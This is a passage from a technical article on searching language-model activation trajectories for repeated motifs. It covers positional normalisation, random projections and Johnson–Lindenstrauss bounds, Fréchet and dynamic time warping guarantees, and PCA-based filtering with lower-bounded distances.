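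To reduce this effect, a researcher can average the vectors at each position over many documents and subtract that average from every vector there. This removes the extra distance between windows at different positions. The distance between two windows at the same position doesn't change, because the same averages are subtracted from both. Few documents are long enough to give good averages for late positions, so it helps to group positions into ranges that double in width, such as 4–7, 8–15 and 16–31.

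In some models this also removes most of the massive activations. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along the first component with the average for its position while the model ran. Llama 3.1 8B's prediction loss stayed at 2.60, whereas using one average for all positions raised it to 4.61. In Qwen2.5-7B, the position averages raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so position does not determine which tokens have massive activations in that model.

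Repeated wording produces the closest matches. In a model that attends only to earlier tokens, two documents that open with the same words have identical activation vectors until the wording diverges. A licence notice at the top of many files therefore produces windows at distance zero from each other. When the same phrase follows different text in two documents, its vectors differ, but each still carries information about its own word.

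Whether these matches matter depends on the purpose of the search. To exclude them, a program can count the identical aligned tokens in each pair and reject pairs whose count exceeds a limit, such as half the window. The count follows the same diagonal rule as the distance.

Another approach is to subtract each token's average vector, which leaves mainly the effect of context. If a token occurs only once in the sample, its average is its own vector and subtraction leaves zero, so stretches of such tokens would match perfectly. Computing the averages from a larger, separate collection of text avoids this. Subtracting averages for broad classes of tokens instead would remove little, because classes such as digits and word beginnings accounted for only 2% to 4% of the variance around the mean in Tuomi's measurements.

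### Normalising tokens or windows

Time-series researchers usually z-normalise, rescaling each channel within each window to mean zero and unit variance, as Yeh does. For sensors, this removes drift and differences in calibration. For activations, the channels are the d coordinates, and subtracting their means over a window may remove information about the subject of the passage. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives every channel equal weight, however little it varies.

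Here are three windows of four tokens with two channels:

| Window | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 5.00, 5.01, 5.01, 5.00 |
| V | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 5.01, 5.00, 5.00, 5.01 |
| W | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 5.00, 5.01, 5.01, 5.00 |

U and V agree in the first channel and differ by a hundredth in the second. After z-normalisation, both channels vary between −1 and 1. U and V then have opposite values in the second channel, which adds 16 to their squared distance, while the large difference between U and W in the first channel adds only 8. The nearly flat channel therefore makes W the closest window to U. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 5 are about 0.03 apart, so rounding alone can produce more variation than the second channel has here. A completely flat channel needs a separate rule, because its standard deviation is zero and z-normalisation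 would divide by it.

The order of z-normalisation and projection also matters. Suppose the projection adds the two channels together:

| Treatment | Squared distance, U to V | Squared distance, U to W |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 200 |
| z-normalise | 16 | 8 |
| Project, then z-normalise | 0.00002 | 8 |
| z-normalise, then project | 16 | 8 |

V is the closest window to U if we project first, but W is closest if we z-normalise first. Projecting first adds the channels together before z-normalisation can rescale them, so the first channel dominates the sum. The two orders are guaranteed to agree only if the projection doesn't mix channels, for example if it keeps some and drops the rest.

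If the motif definition uses z-normalised distances, the program must normalise each window before projecting it. Each token belongs to up to m windows and is scaled differently in each, so the program has to project every window separately and can no longer reuse work along diagonals. In the earlier example of a million tokens, the reduced search would then take half as many multiplications as the full-width search for plain distances, instead of one sixty-fourth as many.

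Scaling each token's vector avoids this problem because the result does not depend on the window, so a program can scale once, before the projection, and still reuse work. A researcher who only wants to ignore each window's average level can subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation. The result is the same whether the subtraction comes before or after any linear projection.

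## Random linear projection and what its distance guarantee covers

The k × d matrix for a random linear projection needs no training and no sample of activations. If its entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/k, squared distances come out right on average. Any one distance comes out somewhat too long or too short, and a search loses or invents matches when these errors are large. (Chiu, Keogh and Lonardi use the name "random projection" for something else, a random choice of positions in a word of symbols.)

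### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

In 1984, William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that for any n points there is a linear map into k dimensions that changes no squared distance between them by more than a fraction ε, as long as k is at least some constant times ln n/ε². This minimum does not depend on the original number of dimensions, so a wider model needs no more dimensions after projection than a narrow one.

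The proof for a Gaussian matrix starts with a single pair of points. Let z be the difference between them. Each row of the matrix turns z into one number, the dot product of the row with z, and the k rows give k independent normal numbers with variance |z|²/k. The reduced squared distance is the sum of their squares, so it equals |z|² times the average of k squared standard normal variables. This average is close to 1 when k is large. The probability that it misses 1 by more than ε is at most

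2 exp(−(k/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3))

The rest of the proof is a union bound, which says that the probability of at least one failure is no larger than the sum of the separate failure probabilities. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points. If each pair fails with probability at most 2/n², the total is below 1, so at least one matrix must work for every pair. Solving for k gives

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses a bound of the same form in a theoretical construction to reduce a transformer's width, so that it grows with the logarithm of the text's length rather than with the length itself.

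The formula guarantees only that a good matrix exists. The chance of drawing one at the first attempt could be as low as 1/n. For a 99% chance, the numerator has to grow from 4 ln n to 4 ln n + 2 ln 100. For a text of a million tokens, the two versions give:

| Distortion ε | k for a good matrix to exist | k for a 99% chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11,842 | 13,816 |
| 0.3 | 1,535 | 1,791 |
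| 0.5 | 663 | 774 |

At ε = 0.1, the projected vectors would be almost three times as long as Llama 3.1 8B's original activations, which have 4,096 dimensions. At k = 64, the size used for the estimates above, the formula guarantees distances for at most 14 tokens. For a million tokens, it requires at least 332 dimensions at any ε between 0 and 1, because ε²/2 − ε³/3 never exceeds 1/6 in that range.

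No other method can do much better on every dataset. Kasper Green Larsen and Jelani Nelson proved in 2017 that some sets of n points need on the order of ln n/ε² dimensions, which matches the lemma up to a constant factor.

The constant in the formula can be lowered a little. For small ε the formula is close to 8 ln n/ε², and *Representational Capacity* (2026) tested whether 8 is larger than necessary by generating random unit vectors and measuring the largest similarity between any two. The best of 1,000 draws at each size fitted a constant of about 3.03. But this experiment measured dot products between nearly perpendicular vectors, and after a random projection the relative variance of a squared distance is 2/k, twice the variance of such a dot product. The reduction in the constant should therefore be smaller for distances.

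Activation vectors may also need a smaller k than the worst case requires. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies a version of the lemma for smooth surfaces. If a network's activations lie on a surface with few intrinsic dimensions, the required k depends mainly on that number and on how sharply the surface curves, rather than on the number of tokens. The guarantee then covers every point on the surface, including activation vectors outside the sample. However, the existence of such a surface is a hypothesis, and a sharply curved one could still require a large k.

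### From tokens to windows

If the projection changes the squared distance between any two tokens by at most a fraction ε, it also changes the squared distance between any two windows by at most a fraction ε, because the window distance is a sum of m squared token distances. The distortion bound used above for thresholds and rankings therefore holds for every pair of windows and every window length at once, and k need not grow with m. The bound also holds if the sum leaves out some pairs of tokens, such as those with massive activations.

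The guarantee also applies to dynamic time warping, which considers every allowed alignment of two passages, adds the squared distances between the tokens that each alignment pairs, and takes the smallest total. The projection changes each total by at most a fraction ε. The total for the best full-space alignment therefore grows to at most 1 + ε times its old value, and the new minimum can't be higher than that. Whichever alignment is best after projection had a full-space total at least as large as the old minimum, so the new minimum is at least 1 − ε times the old one. The best alignment itself can change, so a researcher who wants to know which tokens correspond should recompute it in the full space.

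Subtracting each window's average requires a slightly larger k. The difference between two tokens then includes the averages of both windows, so it is no longer a difference between two of the original points. A union bound over these new differences adds 2 ln m to the numerator of the formula. With a million tokens and windows of m = 32 tokens, this raises k by an eighth.

### Distances between curves

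Some time-series researchers join successive points with straight lines and compare the resulting curves, usually by their Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, both free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both reach the end. This distance depends on points between the recorded ones, which the lemma does not cover.

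Meintrup, Munteanu and Rohde (2019), in *Random Projections and Sampling Algorithms for Clustering of High-Dimensional Polygonal Curves*, gave the first explicit bound for this case. They projected the corners of n curves, each with up to m corners, into a number of dimensions of order ln(nm)/ε² and joined them up again. Let F and F′ be the Fréchet distance between two curves before and after projection, and let α be the longest straight segment in either. With constant probability, every pair of curves satisfies

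(1 − ε)²F² − 2εα² ≤ F′² ≤ (1 + ε)²F² + 2εα²

where ε now limits the relative error in plain distances, not squared ones.

The additive term 2εα² would make the bound almost useless for activations, because successive tokens often have very different vectors. If ordinary activation vectors are 50 units long and roughly perpendicular, α² is about 5,000, and the additive term at ε = 0.1 is 1,000. Two curves at a Fréchet distance of 20 could then be anywhere from 0 to 38.5 apart after projection.

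Meintrup and colleagues believed that the additive term was necessary and constructed an example to support this. One curve is a straight segment of length α. The other runs alongside it with an extra corner in the middle, and the Fréchet distance between them is √5 for any α. A map can preserve all distances between corners to within a fraction ε and still misplace the middle corner by an amount that grows with α. When they tested random projections on this example, however, the error exceeded the Fréchet distance only when α was above 10¹⁵. Double-precision numbers near 10¹⁵ are 1/8 apart, so the error could come from rounding.

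Psarros and Rohde (2022), in *Random projections for curves in high dimensions*, proved that the additive term disappears for linear maps, with k still of order ln(nm)/ε². The earlier proof used only the distances between corners. A linear map also sends every point on a segment to the corresponding point on the projected segment, which rules out the behaviour in the example. It is then fairly easy to show that distances do not grow too much. To show that they do not shrink too much, Psarros and Rohde construct four vectors from a corner of one curve and the line through a segment of another. They prove that if the matrix roughly preserves those four vectors, it also roughly preserves the distance from the corner to every point on the line. The matrix has to preserve all these extra vectors, but their number grows only as a power of nm, so the logarithm in k grows only by a constant factor.

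Very small values of k can still distort distances badly. Psarros and Rohde describe earlier work by Anne Driemel and Amer Krivošija, which showed that projecting onto a single random line shrinks both the Fréchet distance and the dynamic time warping distance by a factor proportional to m for some curves with m corners. Reducing the number of tokens instead doesn't avoid distortion either, because Meintrup and colleagues proved that no random method of removing corners can preserve the Fréchet distance to within a factor smaller than √2.

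The discrete Fréchet distance is usually the better choice for activations. It uses only the corners of each trajectory, which are the tokens' activation vectors, so its guarantee follows from the distances between those vectors, as it does for dynamic time warping. The continuous Fréchet distance also uses the straight lines between corners, which pass through points that the network never computed.

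### The error for one pair of windows

The lemma bounds the largest error among all pairs, but a researcher using k = 64 also needs to know the typical error for one pair. For windows, the typical error depends on the directions in which the two passages differ.

Let Δ be the m × d matrix whose rows are the differences between aligned tokens. Take one row g of the random matrix, before scaling, so that its entries have variance 1. It contributes |Δg|² to the reduced squared distance. After a suitable rotation, this contribution is

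λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + …

where the λs are the eigenvalues of ΔΔᵀ and the zs are independent standard normal variables. Its mean is Σλ, which equals D², and its variance is 2Σλ². The reduced squared distance is the average of k such contributions, so its mean is also D² and its variance is 2Σλ²/k. Dividing the variance by D⁴ gives the relative variance:

2Σλ² / (k(Σλ)²) = 2/(kr), where r = (Σλ)²/Σλ²

The number r is the effective rank of the difference. It is 1 if all the token differences lie along a single line, and m if they are perpendicular to one another and equally long.

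If two windows of two tokens differ by (3, 0) at both tokens, the matrix ΔΔᵀ has eigenvalues 18 and 0, and r is 1. If they differ by (3, 0) at one token and (0, 3) at the other, both eigenvalues are 9 and r is 2. The squared distance is 18 in both cases. The projection makes the same error at both tokens in the first case, but in the second the differences are perpendicular, so the two errors are independent and partly cancel.

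At k = 64, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 17.7% of its true value for an effective rank of 1, and 6.25% for an effective rank of 8. If all m token differences have the same length and the cosine between any two of them is c, the effective rank is m/(1 + (m − 1)c²). For windows of 32 tokens this gives:

| Cosine between token differences | Effective rank | Standard deviation at k = 64 |
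|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 24.4 | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 9.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 17.7% |

Even a moderate shared direction removes most of the benefit of a long window. A researcher can compute r for any candidate pair from the dot products between its token differences, because these are the entries of ΔΔᵀ and Σλ² is the sum of their squares.

Signal-processing researchers have studied the same problem. If the m vectors of a window are joined end to end into one vector with m × d entries, projecting each token with the same small matrix is equivalent to multiplying this long vector by a large matrix with copies of the small one along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues (2012) call this a repeated block-diagonal matrix in *The Restricted Isometry Property for Random Block Diagonal Matrices*, and give the example of measuring every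 frame of a video in the same way. They explain that the chance of a large error depends on how evenly the signal's energy is spread over the blocks and on how close the blocks are to being perpendicular. The effective rank combines both in one number.

Rozell, Yap and colleagues (2010) found in *Concentration of measure for block diagonal matrices with repeated blocks* that, in the best case, large errors become unlikely at the same rate with a repeated matrix as with a fully dense one, which mixes all the tokens of a window together. The formula above is consistent with this, since a repeated matrix with r = m has a relative variance of 2/(km), the same as a dense matrix with km rows.

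The worst case is two passages that follow the same path at a constant offset, so that every activation vector in one is displaced by the same vector, perhaps because the passages are in different languages. All the token differences are then identical and r is 1. If the random matrix shrinks that vector by 20%, it shrinks the difference at every token by 20%, and a longer window doesn't reduce the error. Subtracting each window's average before projection would remove the offset, but the two passages would then match exactly, which is right only if the definition of a motif ignores such offsets.

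A single massive activation also brings the effective rank close to 1, because nearly all of the squared distance then comes from one token.

Using a different random matrix for each position in the window would fix the problem with a constant offset, because the errors at different tokens would be independent. Eftekhari and colleagues also study such matrices, for which the distance guarantee depends only on how the energy is spread across the window. But a program could no longer reuse work along diagonals, as with z-normalised windows.

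The projection error is proportional to the whole distance between two windows, so a large difference along an irrelevant direction can hide the differences along all the others. Suppose one direction accounts for 90% of the squared distance. At k = 64, the projection error from that direction alone has a standard deviation of about 16% of the total squared distance, more than the 10% that all the other directions contribute. Removing the irrelevant direction before projecting avoids this error.

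The formula also predicts that errors fall in proportion to 1/√k, and measurements on a related kind of trajectory, the path of a model's weights during training, roughly agree. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) projected this path and compared the ratio of two singular values before and after projection. The mean error was 9.6% with 50 dimensions, 5.4% with 200 and 2.5% with 1,000. Increasing k twenty-fold therefore reduced the mean error by a factor of 3.8, compared with a predicted 4.5. The largest errors were more than twice the mean, at 22.4% with 50 dimensions and 6.4% with 1,000.

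### Matches that arise by chance

Errors of a few per cent seldom matter for one pair, but a search over a million tokens compares about 5×10¹¹ pairs of windows, enough for rare errors to become common. Suppose all these pairs are unrelated and lie at the same typical distance T, and the search returns every pair whose distance after projection is below T/2. The search then returns a false motif only if the projection shrinks a pair's squared distance to less than a quarter of its true value.

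Suppose also that each difference has two equal eigenvalues, so that r = 2. The ratio D′²/T² is then the average of 2k squared standard normal variables. The probability of a match is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2k degrees of freedom falls below k/2, which is 0.0011 at k = 8 and about 1.4×10⁻¹⁹ at k = 64. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives the expected number of chance matches. The table adds the case of a constant offset, where r = 1:

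| k | Expected chance matches, r = 1 | Expected chance matches, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9×10⁹ | 5×10⁸ |
| 16 | 5×10⁸ | 2×10⁶ |
| 32 | 2×10⁶ | 66 |
| 64 | 66 | 10⁻⁷ |

With equal eigenvalues, only the product of k and the effective rank matters, so doubling either has the same effect. At an effective rank of 8, even k = 8 would produce only 66 chance matches.

The calculation assumes that the entries of the matrix are independent and normal, and that the matrix was chosen without looking at the activations. It doesn't assume that the pairs of windows are independent, because expected numbers add even when the pairs are dependent. The pairs are strongly dependent because neighbouring windows share all but one of their tokens and the same matrix projects every pair, so chance matches come in clusters. One matrix might produce thousands of matches and another none, and the 5×10⁸ matches at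 k = 8 would correspond to far fewer distinct passages. The result for k = 64 still holds, because the probability of at least one match is never larger than the expected number of matches.

The assumption that all unrelated pairs are equally far apart is weaker. Suppose one pair in a thousand lies at 0.7T instead of T, still well outside the threshold. The projection then only has to shrink its squared distance by about half to bring it within the threshold. With r = 2 and k = 64, this happens to about 400 of the 5×10⁸ such pairs. In real text, most false motifs will probably come from pairs that were already fairly close, so a researcher should check the distribution of distances before choosing k.

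The chance of losing any given motif, by contrast, does not depend on the length of the text. Take a true motif at a distance of 0.4T whose windows differ by a constant offset. The search misses it if the projection stretches its squared distance by a factor of more than 1.56, which has a probability of 13% at k = 8 and 0.3% at k = 64. A motif that survives may still change rank, depending on the gap between its distance and that of the next pair.

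Filter-and-verify removes the false motifs, but it requires that reduced distances never exceed the true ones (the lower-bounding condition). A Gaussian matrix breaks this condition because it lengthens about half of all distances. Replacing the matrix's rows with perpendicular unit vectors restores the condition. But reducing 4,096 dimensions to 64 this way shrinks squared distances to 1/64 of their true values on average, so nearly all unrelated pairs pass the filter, which makes it useless.

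The researcher has to scale the distances back up and accept a small risk of losing a motif. One option is to double the filter's squared threshold. At k = 64, in the worst case of a constant offset, the filter then loses a motif exactly at the original threshold of T/2 with a probability of about 4 in a million. About 0.03% of the unrelated pairs at distance T pass the filter, which is 1.4×10⁸ pairs. Checking them from scratch takes about 1.8×10¹³ multiplications, and the reduced search takes 3.2×10¹³. The total is about one-fortieth of the 2×10¹⁵ that a full-width search needs. Pairs closer than T would add candidates, but many more could be checked before the saving disappears.

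### Random sketches in practice

Researchers already use random projections of activations, often called sketches, though mostly for tasks easier than finding motifs. In *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied which layers of a language model are easiest to imitate with a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. They ranked the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by a score based on how each layer's activations are distributed. To save computation, they first reduced each activation vector from 4,096 numbers to 64, using the same random matrix with perpendicular columns for every layer of a given model.

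Repeating the ranking with larger sketches and with the full vectors put the layers in almost the same order. The Spearman correlation with the original ranking, which is 1 for identical orders, was between 0.987 and 0.989, although individual statistics changed with the size of the sketch.

This result is encouraging for summaries of a layer, but says little about pairs of windows. Kong and colleagues averaged the activation vectors over each text, so a text became one point instead of a trajectory. Each score then summarised thousands of these points, which averages out much of the projection error, and the ranking had only 32 or 36 layers to put in order. (The score includes an "effective rank", but theirs is the total variance of a layer divided by its largest eigenvalue, and does not describe the difference between two windows.)

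In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) compared vision networks with brain recordings and human judgements. They used a sparse random projection to 4,096 dimensions only to choose the best layer of each network, then extracted that layer again at full width for the final comparison. A motif search could likewise use projected vectors to choose a layer or a window length, and the full vectors to report distances.

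*LOCKR* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) feeds the sketch to a classifier instead of using it to calculate distances. The paper studies diffusion language models, which write a text by revising all of it over many steps, and tries to detect when such a model has settled on a wrong answer. It reduces the activations to 128 numbers with matrices of random signs, one fixed matrix per layer, and trains a small recurrent network on the resulting sequence. This sequence outperformed both a single snapshot of the activations and surface signals such as the model's confidence. The sketches therefore retain information about how the activations change from step to step, although a classifier can succeed even if many distances are wrong. Because each layer has its own matrix, distances between vectors from different layers are meaningless.

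Dimitris Achlioptas proved in 2003 that a projection matrix of random signs gives the same distance guarantee as one of normally distributed numbers. He also proved that the guarantee still holds if about two-thirds of the entries are zero, which reduces computation. Jiří Matoušek showed in 2008 that the matrix can be even sparser, but only for vectors whose length is well spread over their coordinates. Activation vectors with massive activations don't meet this condition, because a few coordinates account for most of their length.

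The sparsest random projection keeps a random selection of coordinates, so each row of its matrix has a single non-zero entry. Neuroscientists have to use it when they can record only some of a brain's cells. In *Blazed oblique plane microscopy reveals scale-invariant inference of brain-wide population activity*, Hoffmann, Henninger and colleagues (2023) recorded up to 41,000 active neurons at once in *Danionella cerebrum*, a tiny transparent fish, and represented the brain's activity at each moment as a vector. They calculated how much the distances between moments changed when they kept only a random sample of cells, or only the averages of small cubes of tissue. For the same number of channels, the distortion with single cells was 1.2 ± 0.2 times the distortion with cubes.

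Hoffmann and colleagues point out that treating a sample of cells as a random projection requires the simplifying assumption that the activity has no preferred orientation relative to the cells. Language models violate the corresponding assumption when a few fixed coordinates hold the massive activations. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* kept 32 of 1,024 coordinates in each layer. If one coordinate holds 90% of the squared distance between two vectors, a random selection of this size has a 1 in 32 chance of including it. The rescaled squared distance is about 29 times the true value if that coordinate is included and about a tenth of the true value if it isn't. A Gaussian matrix with 32 rows would estimate the same squared distance with a standard deviation of 25% of the true value.

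## Projecting to principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the k directions in which a sample of activations varies most and projects onto them. A random projection doesn't take this variation into account, so PCA usually preserves much more of the distance between two typical tokens with the same number of dimensions. But PCA is accurate only on average over the sample used to fit it, so it may be less accurate for a motif, which is by definition an unusual pair of windows.

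### Fitting the projection

The researcher first collects N activation vectors from one layer, prepared in the same way as the vectors to be searched. (Otherwise massive activations may take up the first component.) The next step is to compute their mean μ, subtract it from each vector, and stack the results into an N × d matrix X. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

X = USVᵀ

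The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal of S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …. The variance of the sample along the jth column is s_j²/N. With V_k as the first k columns, each activation vector x becomes

y = V_kᵀ(x − μ)

Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, describe PCA as compressing the data and then reconstructing it, using the directions that minimise the total squared error between the centred data and the reconstruction. Course notes by SOCR, a statistics project at the University of Michigan, prove that these directions also keep the most variance.

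Centring doesn't change the distances between activations, so it matters here only because it affects which directions PCA finds. Without it, the first direction would tend to point towards the mean, even if tokens hardly differ along that direction.

Building the d × d matrix XᵀX from a million tokens takes about 1.7×10¹³ multiplications at a width of 4,096, roughly half as many as the search takes at k = 64. Using a sample of 100,000 tokens reduces the number of multiplications for building the matrix tenfold.

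PCA fitted to a small sample overstates the share of variance that its top components hold. If activations varied equally in all 4,096 directions, any 64 orthogonal directions would hold 1.6% of the variance. But a sample of 1,000 tokens spans at most 999 dimensions after centring, so its top 64 components would hold at least 6.4% of the sample's variance. Researchers should therefore measure the components' share of variance on texts that were not used to fit them.

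The sample used to fit the components should also cover the positions to be searched. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the intrinsic dimension of activations, estimated at each position across many texts, rises steadily as a text goes on. Components fitted only to the openings of texts may therefore miss directions that matter later.

SOCR's notes list three ways to choose k. Parallel analysis keeps components whose variance exceeds what uncorrelated data would produce. The broken-stick rule compares the components' shares of the variance with the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at random. Cross-validation measures reconstruction error on data left out of the fit. These methods estimate how many components stand out from noise, but a motif search may need a different number. A more direct test is to sample pairs of windows, compute their distances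 in the full space and at several values of k, and choose the smallest k at which few enough pairs that are far apart in the full space pass the filter.

The number of components needed depends on the layer. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that early layers spread their variance over more components than later ones. Li and Subramani's counts for Llama 3.1 8B only partly agree, because the middle layer needed the most components. Even the last layer needed more than a thousand to cover 90% of the variance, so keeping 64 would leave out a substantial part of the variance at any of these layers.

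### Unscaled distances can only shrink

The principal directions are perpendicular unit vectors, so the distance between two windows after projection never exceeds their original distance. Filter-and-verify requires this lower-bounding property, which holds for every pair of windows, including pairs from texts not used to fit PCA.

Projecting onto perpendicular random directions also never increases distances, but at k = 64 it keeps only 1/64 of the squared distance on average, too little for a useful filter. With principal components, the average share equals the share of variance kept. If 64 components hold half the variance, a typical unrelated pair at distance T keeps a squared distance of about T²/2. A filter with a threshold of T/2 accepts squared distances up to T²/4, so it can reject many unrelated pairs without rescaling.

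Researchers often whiten the components, dividing each by its standard deviation so that all have equal variance. After whitening, the distance between two projected points is no longer a lower bound on their original distance. If a component has a standard deviation of 0.1, a difference of 0.2 along it adds 0.04 to the original squared distance but 4 to the whitened one. A search with a distance threshold can then reject a true motif. Standardising the original coordinates before PCA can cause the same error.

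Multiplying all whitened distances by the smallest standard deviation among the kept components restores the lower bound, because no component then contributes more to the distance than it did before whitening. But this can make the filter very weak. If the smallest standard deviation is 0.5, squared differences along a component with a standard deviation of 10 shrink to 1/400 of their original size. Leaving the components unscaled is better unless the definition of a motif calls for whitened distances.

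### Motifs in low-variance directions

A close pair remains close after projection, but it can still fall far down the ranking, because pairs that differ mainly in the discarded directions move ahead of it. Suppose each activation vector has three numbers, with variances of 100, 4 and 4 over a large sample, and PCA keeps only the first. This retains 93% of the variance. Four windows of two tokens come from a passage in which the first number is always high:

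- E = (10, 2, 2), (12, 2, −2)
- F = (13, 2, 2), (9, 2, −2)
- G = (10, −2, −2), (12, −2, 2)
- H = (11, −2, 2), (12, 2, 2)

| Pair | Squared distance, full space | Squared distance, first component |
|---|---|---|
| E and F | 18 | 18 |
| E and H | 33 | 1 |
| G and H | 33 | 1 |
| F and H | 45 | 13 |
| E and G | 64 | 0 |
| F and G | 82 | 18 |

E and F are the closest pair in the full space because their second and third numbers are the same. After projection they tie for the farthest apart, and E and G, which have opposite values in the discarded directions, appear identical. A filter with a squared threshold of 20 would still keep E and F, but it would also keep every other pair.

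The same can happen on a larger scale. Suppose PCA keeps one component with a variance of 1,000 and discards 1,000 components with a variance of 1 each, so it keeps half the variance. Two unrelated tokens then have an average squared distance of 4,000 before projection, half of it from the discarded components. A motif pair that matches in every discarded component and has a squared difference of 500 in the kept one is closer than practically any unrelated pair. After projection, if the activations are normally distributed, 38% of unrelated pairs have a squared difference below 500 and so rank ahead of the motif pair.

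The problem is much smaller when the kept variance is spread over many components. If 64 equal components shared the same variance of 1,000, only about 66 in 5×10¹¹ unrelated pairs would rank ahead. Both cases keep half the variance, so that share alone is not enough to predict how well the projection preserves a ranking.

Abdullah, Andoni and colleagues (2014) describe the same failure for nearest neighbours in *Spectral Approaches to Nearest Neighbor Search*. PCA minimises an average error, so a few points that lie along otherwise unused directions have little influence on the components. The projection discards most of what makes these points different, so they can land closer to a query than its true nearest neighbour. To prevent this, Abdullah and colleagues fit PCA, set aside the points it captures well, and fit it again to the rest, which gives each group its own components. In a motif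 search, this would complicate comparisons between windows whose tokens fall into different groups.

They also prove that PCA can succeed where random projection fails. In their model, the points lie in a low-dimensional subspace until noise spread over all dimensions moves them by more than the distance to their nearest neighbours. For example, suppose two pairs have squared distances of 1 and 1.5, and noise spread over 4,096 dimensions adds about 4 to each. The totals are 5 and 5.5, a ratio of only 1.1, so a random projection to 64 dimensions can easily reverse their order. If PCA recovers a 64-dimensional subspace containing the original points, it keeps only 1/64 of the noise. The squared distances become about 1.06 and 1.56, and their ratio rises to 1.47.

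Activations resemble this model only if their low-variance directions contain mostly noise. That is not a safe assumption for language models, because a low-variance feature can be essential to the answer, as in the network that Lampinen and colleagues trained.

### Forty components and half the variance

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) applied PCA to trajectories from eight language models that answered benchmark questions step by step. They recorded the last layer's activation vector after each sentence, which gave about 9,800 trajectories with about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps in total. The first 40 principal components held about half the variance. For activation vectors with 2,048 dimensions, 40 random directions would hold about 2%.

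It isn't entirely clear what this half refers to. The main text describes PCA of the sentence vectors, whereas the appendix describes PCA of the changes from one sentence to the next. The appendix also gives 0.50 as the square root of the discarded share, which would mean the components held 75%. Only PCA of the vectors would directly give the average squared distance kept between two sentences. PCA of the changes finds the directions in which a text moves, and two texts can move in similar ways while staying far apart.

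In a second dataset, 40 components held about 87% of the variance. The dataset contained about 3,000 trajectories of roughly 50 sentences each, from two models responding to twelve themes of misinformation. Its texts covered a narrower range of subjects, and Carson and Reisizadeh standardised every coordinate before PCA, so the two percentages are not comparable. They also whitened the components, so distances after projection are no longer guaranteed to be lower bounds on the original distances.

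Carson and Reisizadeh wanted to predict how reasoning develops, and chose 40 components partly to keep the model manageable. Their model explained 74% of the variance in the next sentence's vector when its predicted movement was confined to these components. Without the projection, it explained 60%, perhaps because the larger model fitted noise. They do not claim that the trajectories stay within the 40 dimensions.

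The result suggests that a filter for motif search could work reasonably well on sentence vectors, provided the half refers to the vectors themselves. It does not show how much of the distance between two particular passages the projection preserves. It also does not carry over directly to tokens, whose vectors contain more detail about individual words. The trajectories in the first dataset averaged only about four steps, so a search for longer repeated sequences would have to compare different trajectories.

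### Storing the length of the discarded part

One extra number per token recovers some of the lost information. Let u be the discarded part of a centred activation vector and r its length. The program can compute r without storing u, because r² is the squared length of the centred vector minus the squared length of y. For two tokens, the discarded part of their squared distance is

|u₁ − u₂|² = r₁² + r₂² − 2u₁·u₂

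The dot product u₁·u₂ always lies between −r₁r₂ and r₁r₂, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Adding up the aligned tokens of two windows gives

K + Σ(r₁ − r₂)² ≤ D² ≤ K + Σ(r₁ + r₂)²

where K is the squared distance in the kept components. Thordsen and Schubert (2022), in *On Projections to Linear Subspaces*, derive this bound for any set of perpendicular directions. With no directions at all, it reduces to the triangle inequality. They build their directions from randomly chosen data points, partly because principal components can be sensitive to noise in small samples.

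To use the lower limit in a search, the program can append r to each reduced vector as an extra coordinate. The ordinary squared distance between the longer vectors then equals the lower limit. At k = 64, the extra coordinate adds 1.6% to storage and computation, and the program can still reuse work along diagonals.

The extra coordinate helps more when the discarded lengths differ more. If the lengths are 30 and 45 and the discarded parts are perpendicular, those parts add 2,925 to the squared distance, and the extra coordinate recovers 225 of this, or 8%. In the example with windows E to H, every token has a discarded length of √8, so the extra coordinate recovers nothing. The lower and upper limits on the squared distance are 18 and 82 for E and F, and 0 and 64 for E and G. E and F lie exactly at their lower limit and E and G at their upper limit, so neither limit can be tightened using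 this information alone.

The upper limit can confirm a motif without checking the full vectors only when the discarded lengths are small. If PCA discards half the variance, a token with a typical discarded length r has r² = T²/4, where T is now the typical distance between two unrelated tokens. The upper limit for two such tokens is then at least T², even if they are identical.

In *Compressive Mining*, Vlachos, Freris and Kyrillidis (2014) obtain tighter limits on the distances between sequences by keeping each sequence's own largest coefficients. No omitted coefficient can be larger than the smallest one kept, which further restricts the possible distances. They use the limits to select candidates, then check these against the uncompressed data.

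Replacing the lower limit with an estimate is riskier. *Effective and General Distance Computation for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2024) estimates the full distance from the first components, then subtracts a multiple of the error expected from leaving out the rest. It rejects the pair if the result is still too large, and otherwise adds components until it can reject the pair or has the exact distance. This works well when the omitted components of the two vectors are nearly unrelated, but in repetitions of a motif they are similar. If 4,032 omitted components vary equally and independently, the distance between two identical vectors is about 63 standard deviations below the estimate for unrelated ones. If the method subtracts only a few standard deviations, it could therefore reject an exact repetition.

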